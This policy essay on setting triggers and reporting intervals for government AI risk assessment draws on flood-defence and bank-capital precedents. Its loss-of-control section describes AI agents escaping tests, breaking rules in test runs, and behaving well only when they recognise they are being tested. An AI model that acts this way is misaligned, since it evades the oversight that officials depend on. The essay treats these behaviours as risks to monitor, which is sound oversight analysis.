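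The cycle has at least continued, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) records that a summary of the 15-year monitoring review appeared in August 2026. Checking every five years is reasonable because the sea rose by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, and at that rate it rises by less than 2 cm between reports.

### The capital buffer for banks

Bank regulators have a trigger based on something much less tangible than a tide. In a boom, banks and other lenders may lend too much, and when borrowers stop repaying, banks cut back on lending to everyone. The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital (a bank's own funds for absorbing losses) that regulators require in good times and release in bad ones.

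The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), from an international committee of bank regulators, gives countries a common guide. They divide total private credit by GDP, the size of the economy, and compare the ratio with its long-term trend:

Gap = (credit ÷ GDP × 100) − trend

The guide adds nothing when the gap is under 2 points. At 10 points or more, it adds 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. In between, the amount rises in a straight line:

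Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision chose the numbers 2 and 10 because they gave reasonable results for past banking crises. It also compared the credit gap with other possible indicators and found that the credit gap did best overall. House and share prices often rose before a crisis but fell back too early, and bank profits gave good warning in some crises and poor warning in others.

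The gap can still mislead regulators when GDP falls. If GDP falls by 4% and credit stays the same, the ratio in the example rises from 150 to about 156. With the trend unchanged, the gap grows from 6 to 12, and the buffer implied by the guide doubles to 2.5% while the economy is shrinking. The Basel Committee acknowledges this problem and warns regulators not to follow the guide when the gap has risen only because GDP fell.

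A second problem is that statisticians have to estimate the trend, and later data can change the estimate. If they later decide that the trend was 147 and not 144, the gap was only 3 and the right buffer about 0.3%, so a bank that had raised the full 1.25% would have good reason to complain. The economist Quast shows that gaps for past years keep changing as new data come in, and warns that this can damage a regulator's credibility.

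Supporters of the indicator accept some of this. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, an article from the Bank for International Settlements, concedes that many of the criticisms have merit but defends the gap as a robust single warning sign across many countries and crises. Drehmann reports that the gap's correlation with growth across 53 countries was negative, as critics feared, but small, and came mainly from periods when it would not have affected the buffer. Giese finds that the gap gave advance warning of past crises in Britain and that the revisions do not appear to have mattered much there, but agrees that no single indicator is a perfect guide.

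Regulators therefore keep the final decision. The ECB (2019), the euro area's central bank, describes the system as "guided discretion", in which regulators start from the guide, then consider other data and their own assessments. They may set the buffer above or below the guide, but they have to publish the guide regularly and explain their decision. The trigger requires them to consider raising the buffer and give reasons for their choice, but not to raise it. A regulator under pressure from banks could use that freedom to put off an unpopular increase, though it would have to do so publicly.

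Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer, while a reduction takes effect at once. Because of the notice period, the Basel Committee suggests deciding on the buffer at least every quarter, to reduce the risk that an increase arrives after the boom has ended.

### From a ranked risk to a response: AI-enabled cyberattack

An AI trigger would have to work more like the credit gap than like a tide gauge, but it would be harder to test. The Basel Committee could check its numbers against decades of banking crises, and no such record exists for AI. However, the UK AI Security Institute has a series of measurements that a government could tie to a response.

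The institute built a simulated attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It compared systems using the same computing budget, the amount of processing allowed per attempt. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first system to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

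The institute also estimates how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete to double. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that the newest systems were ahead of even the faster trend.

The chain starts from a risk that officials have already ranked. Suppose the hospital cyberattack is near the top of the list. The following trigger is purely illustrative, and neither the institute nor the government has proposed it:

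| Part of the link | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Named risk | Half of hospitals lose patient records for two weeks |
| Indicator | Best result on the 32-step attack, with the larger computing budget |
| First value | An average of 16 steps |
| Response | Within 30 days, the risk owner estimates the likelihood again, with and without AI |
| Second value | All 32 steps in at least 3 of 10 attempts |
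| Response | Within six months, every hospital proves that it can restore its records from backups, using money set aside in advance |

Setting two thresholds, as the banking guide does, lets officials start with an inexpensive response. The table also has to specify the computing budget, because Opus 4.6 would not have reached the first threshold on the smaller budget.

#### Lead time

According to the institute's results, Opus 4.6 would have reached the first value in February 2026 and Mythos Preview the second in April. The risk owner would have had time to make a new estimate, but the hospitals would not have finished testing their backups until October. It would have helped that Anthropic at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, but the next developer might not restrict access in this way.

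A government that wants more notice has to set the trigger lower. If capability grows at a steady rate,

Trigger = level of concern ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose officials are worried about AI systems that can complete 20-hour hacking tasks, and need a year to prepare. If the length of task that systems can complete doubles every eight months, the trigger should be about 7 hours, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, the trigger should be 3.4 hours. An official who had chosen 7 hours in November 2025 would have learned three months later that it gave only about seven months' notice.

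#### False alarms

Ten attempts is a small sample, so a system with a true success rate of only 10% still has a 7% chance of succeeding at least three times. If the institute tested ten such systems in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 50%.

Officials could require a second set of ten attempts, which would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 5%. But they would also miss more real cases, because a system that truly succeeds 30% of the time has a 62% chance of passing once and a 38% chance of passing twice. The better rule depends on how much work the response takes. Updating the likelihood estimate takes little, so one result should be enough. Hospitals would have to take staff off other work to test their backups, so a repeat is easier to justify there, although working backups are useful whatever causes the next failure.

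#### Whether capability implies harm

A system that can complete a simulated attack will not necessarily do any damage. The institute's simulation had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. An attack on a hospital would also require someone who wants to carry it out and has access to a suitable system, and the hospital's suppliers can use AI to find and repair the same flaws first.

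For that reason, the first response in the table is a new estimate rather than an automatic increase in the score. The risk owner would also need indicators of exposure and vulnerability, such as the share of hospitals using the same software and how long they take to restore their records in a drill. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack from 4% to 8%, but better backups cut the interruption from 14 days to 3. The expected loss would fall from 0.56 to 0.24 days a year, even though the hacking results had worsened.

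The cyberattack chain is therefore sound, though its weakest link is between the indicator and the harm. The institute also needs to have a harder test ready before systems complete all 32 steps every time, because the current test can't measure further improvement after that.

### Where the chain breaks for loss of control

For loss of control, the named risk could be the smaller scenario, in which AI agents escape a test and disable a hospital supplier for a week. A natural indicator is how often systems break the rules in tests. METR already reports cheating. A government could set a trigger at, say, forbidden actions in 5% of test runs, which would prompt a review of the developer's safeguards.

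Nobody has seen enough escapes to know whether rule-breaking in tests rises two years before a serious incident, two weeks before, or not at all. False alarms are also likely, because many systems that pose no danger to a hospital supplier will still cheat on a programming task.

An indicator can mislead officials because its value may fall while the risk rises. If a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves well only in tests, the measured share of forbidden actions drops, and officials see an improvement. They can limit the damage by holding a review when the indicator rises and never relaxing a safeguard because it falls.

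Real incidents are better evidence than tests for this scenario. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a government could have required a review without waiting for any percentage. Such a review would still give early warning of a larger escape if smaller ones come first.

A catastrophe may have no smaller version to learn from. Responding is also harder, because a hospital can repair its backups without anyone's permission, but most governments would need a developer's cooperation, or new legal powers, to stop a system running in the developer's data centres. If officials wait for a trigger before seeking those powers, getting them could easily take all the time the warning provided. For this risk, it makes more sense to begin the slow preparations now and use indicators only to decide whether to speed them up.

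### Where the chain breaks for discriminatory decisions

The harm from discriminatory decisions is easier to measure, but no indicator of it changes before the harm occurs. A benefits agency's records can show that it wrongly refuses more people from one group only after it has refused them.

A trigger can still limit how many people are affected. Suppose an agency's automated system wrongly refuses 4% of applicants from one minority and 2% of other applicants, and 20,000 people from that minority apply each month. The higher rate causes 400 extra wrongful refusals a month. If inspectors check the results monthly and suspend automatic refusals as soon as they find the gap, the total may stay near 400, whereas with a yearly check it would be 4,800.

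Inspectors would need to look at enough cases. If they randomly sampled 1,000 decisions from each group, they would expect about 20 errors in one group and 40 in the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce. With samples of 200, they would expect about 4 and 8, which could easily be chance. A trigger set at twice the other group's error rate would therefore cause many false alarms in a small agency.

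Whether capability implies harm hardly matters here, since a simple formula can discriminate as badly as an advanced model. The chain fails at an earlier step, the requirement for advance warning. Agencies can get some warning by testing a system on old cases before using it on new ones. No such trigger would catch the biased recruitment software, because no public body sees the records of all the companies that use it.

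### Managing the number instead of the risk

Once money or permission depends on an indicator, people have a reason to change its value. The Basel Committee's guide counts credit from all sources, including bonds and lenders other than banks, partly so that banks cannot avoid the buffer by moving loans elsewhere. If a government set a trigger on one hacking test, developers would be similarly tempted to train a system to refuse that test while it remained just as useful to a criminal.

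Ministers can also manipulate the indicator. If a system reaching the trigger value would oblige them to pay for new backups, they might prefer to replace the test, raise the value or reduce the computing budget just before that happens. The Thames planners lowered their limit from 70 closures to 50, which brings the work forward. Raising the limit would save money in the short term, and planners could just as easily describe it as a technical correction.

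Some precautions would take little effort. The institute could keep part of each test secret and rotate the tasks. Officials could change a trigger only at a scheduled revision, publish the reason and state whether the latest results would have crossed the old value. The body that measures the indicator should also be separate from the one that pays for the response. These precautions would not stop a minister determined to change a trigger, but they would make the change visible.

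A government also depends on AI companies for access to the systems it measures. The Environment Agency can read a tide gauge whenever it likes, and bank regulators have official credit statistics. But the AI Security Institute needs developers to give it access to a system before release, preferably without the safeguards that hide the system's full ability. A company that expected a bad result could delay access, offer a weaker version, or refuse.

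The simplest answer is to decide in advance how to respond to missing data. For example, if the institute still has no access to a major new system 30 days before release, the government could treat the first value as reached and start the review anyway. This would remove most of the advantage of refusing access. It wouldn't help with systems that a company uses only internally, since officials may not know they exist.

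### How long an interval is too long

A trigger is no use if nobody checks the indicator in time. When capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows between two reports by a factor of

2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

Four months is a little shorter than the institute's February 2026 estimate for hacking tasks. Seven months is roughly what Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks between 2019 and 2025, using METR's time horizon.

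| Time between reports | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | About 4,100 times | About 116 times |
| 8 years | About 16.8 million times | About 13,400 times |

The bottom rows are not forecasts. If AI systems could complete one-hour tasks today, the eight-year figure in the faster column would mean tasks of 16.8 million hours, or more than 8,000 years of full-time work. No test could measure that, and a lack of chips, money or ideas could end growth at this rate at any time.

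Those intervals are too long because an official could learn little about the present from the last report. After six months, estimates based on the two doubling times differ by a factor of about 1.6. After eight years they differ by a factor of more than 1,200, and a slowdown would widen the range further, so an official relying on a report that old would be guessing. Germany can leave eight years between climate risk analyses because its experts have a fair idea of how much warmer the country will be by the end of that period.

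Officials can also use the formula to choose the interval between reports. If they decide that capability should grow no more than fourfold between reports, the interval can be at most two doubling times, which is eight months in the faster case and 14 in the slower one. They then have to add the interval to the lead time when they set a trigger, because a system may cross the trigger the day after a report comes out. With a four-month doubling time, a year of preparation requires a trigger at an eighth of the level of concern. If officials check the indicator only every six months, they need 18 months' notice, and the trigger falls to about a 23rd of that level.

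The table covers only capability. Exposure and vulnerability usually change more slowly than models, so surveys of them could appear once a year even if capability figures appear every few months.

### Ways to report sooner

#### Shorter intervals

The simplest remedy is to report more often. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, reports every six months. The main drawback is the staff time this takes. Suppose a government ranks 30 AI risks and each takes ten working days to assess, so that a full analysis takes 300 days. Over four years, doing a new analysis every six months instead of just one would take 2,400 days, and the same few experts would have to do most of the work.

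Frequent reports can also make measurement noise look like real change. Under METR's usual scoring rule, the top of its range for GPT-5.6 Sol was eight times the bottom, whereas six months of growth is less than threefold even in the faster case. Two readings six months apart could easily show a fall while capability was rising. Officials should publish the figures but wait for several readings before calling a trend. Under the German rule of seven data points, a first trend takes six years with annual reports and three with six-monthly ones.

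#### Reviews set off by events

Officials could do the full ranking less often and reassess individual risks when an event triggers a review. In the example, if they reassessed five of the 30 risks every six months, those reviews would take 400 days over four years. One full analysis would bring the total to 700 days, less than a third of the time needed to repeat the full analysis every six months.

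The events that prompt a review need to be defined in advance. Otherwise officials will tend to review whatever has been in the newspapers, which are more likely to cover a dramatic escape by AI agents than a steady rise in wrongful refusals. A short list might include a system reaching a trigger, a confirmed incident that harms someone outside the company responsible, and a court ruling against an automated decision system. Slow harms may never produce such an event, so each risk also needs a date by which officials will review it regardless.

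#### Continuous updating

The United Kingdom lets departments reassess any risk in its national assessment whenever the evidence changes, which is the quickest of the three methods. In principle, the owner of the hospital cyberattack risk could have changed its score within weeks of the April 2026 results.

However, updating scores at different times makes them harder to compare. If one department updated its cyberattack score in August and another last looked at disinformation in January, the gap between the two scores may reflect seven months of new AI systems rather than a real difference in risk. Comparing one year's list with the next is also harder, because each contains a different mixture of old and new scores. The method also relies on busy departments to notice that the evidence has changed. They are allowed but not required to update a score, and a department that would have to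 pay for the response has a reason to wait.

Both problems are fairly easy to fix. The government could print the date of the last assessment beside every score and publish a fixed copy of the whole list each year, so that readers can compare it with the previous year's. A trigger would create the missing duty. Once a system reached the trigger, the department would have 30 days to update its score or explain why it had not.
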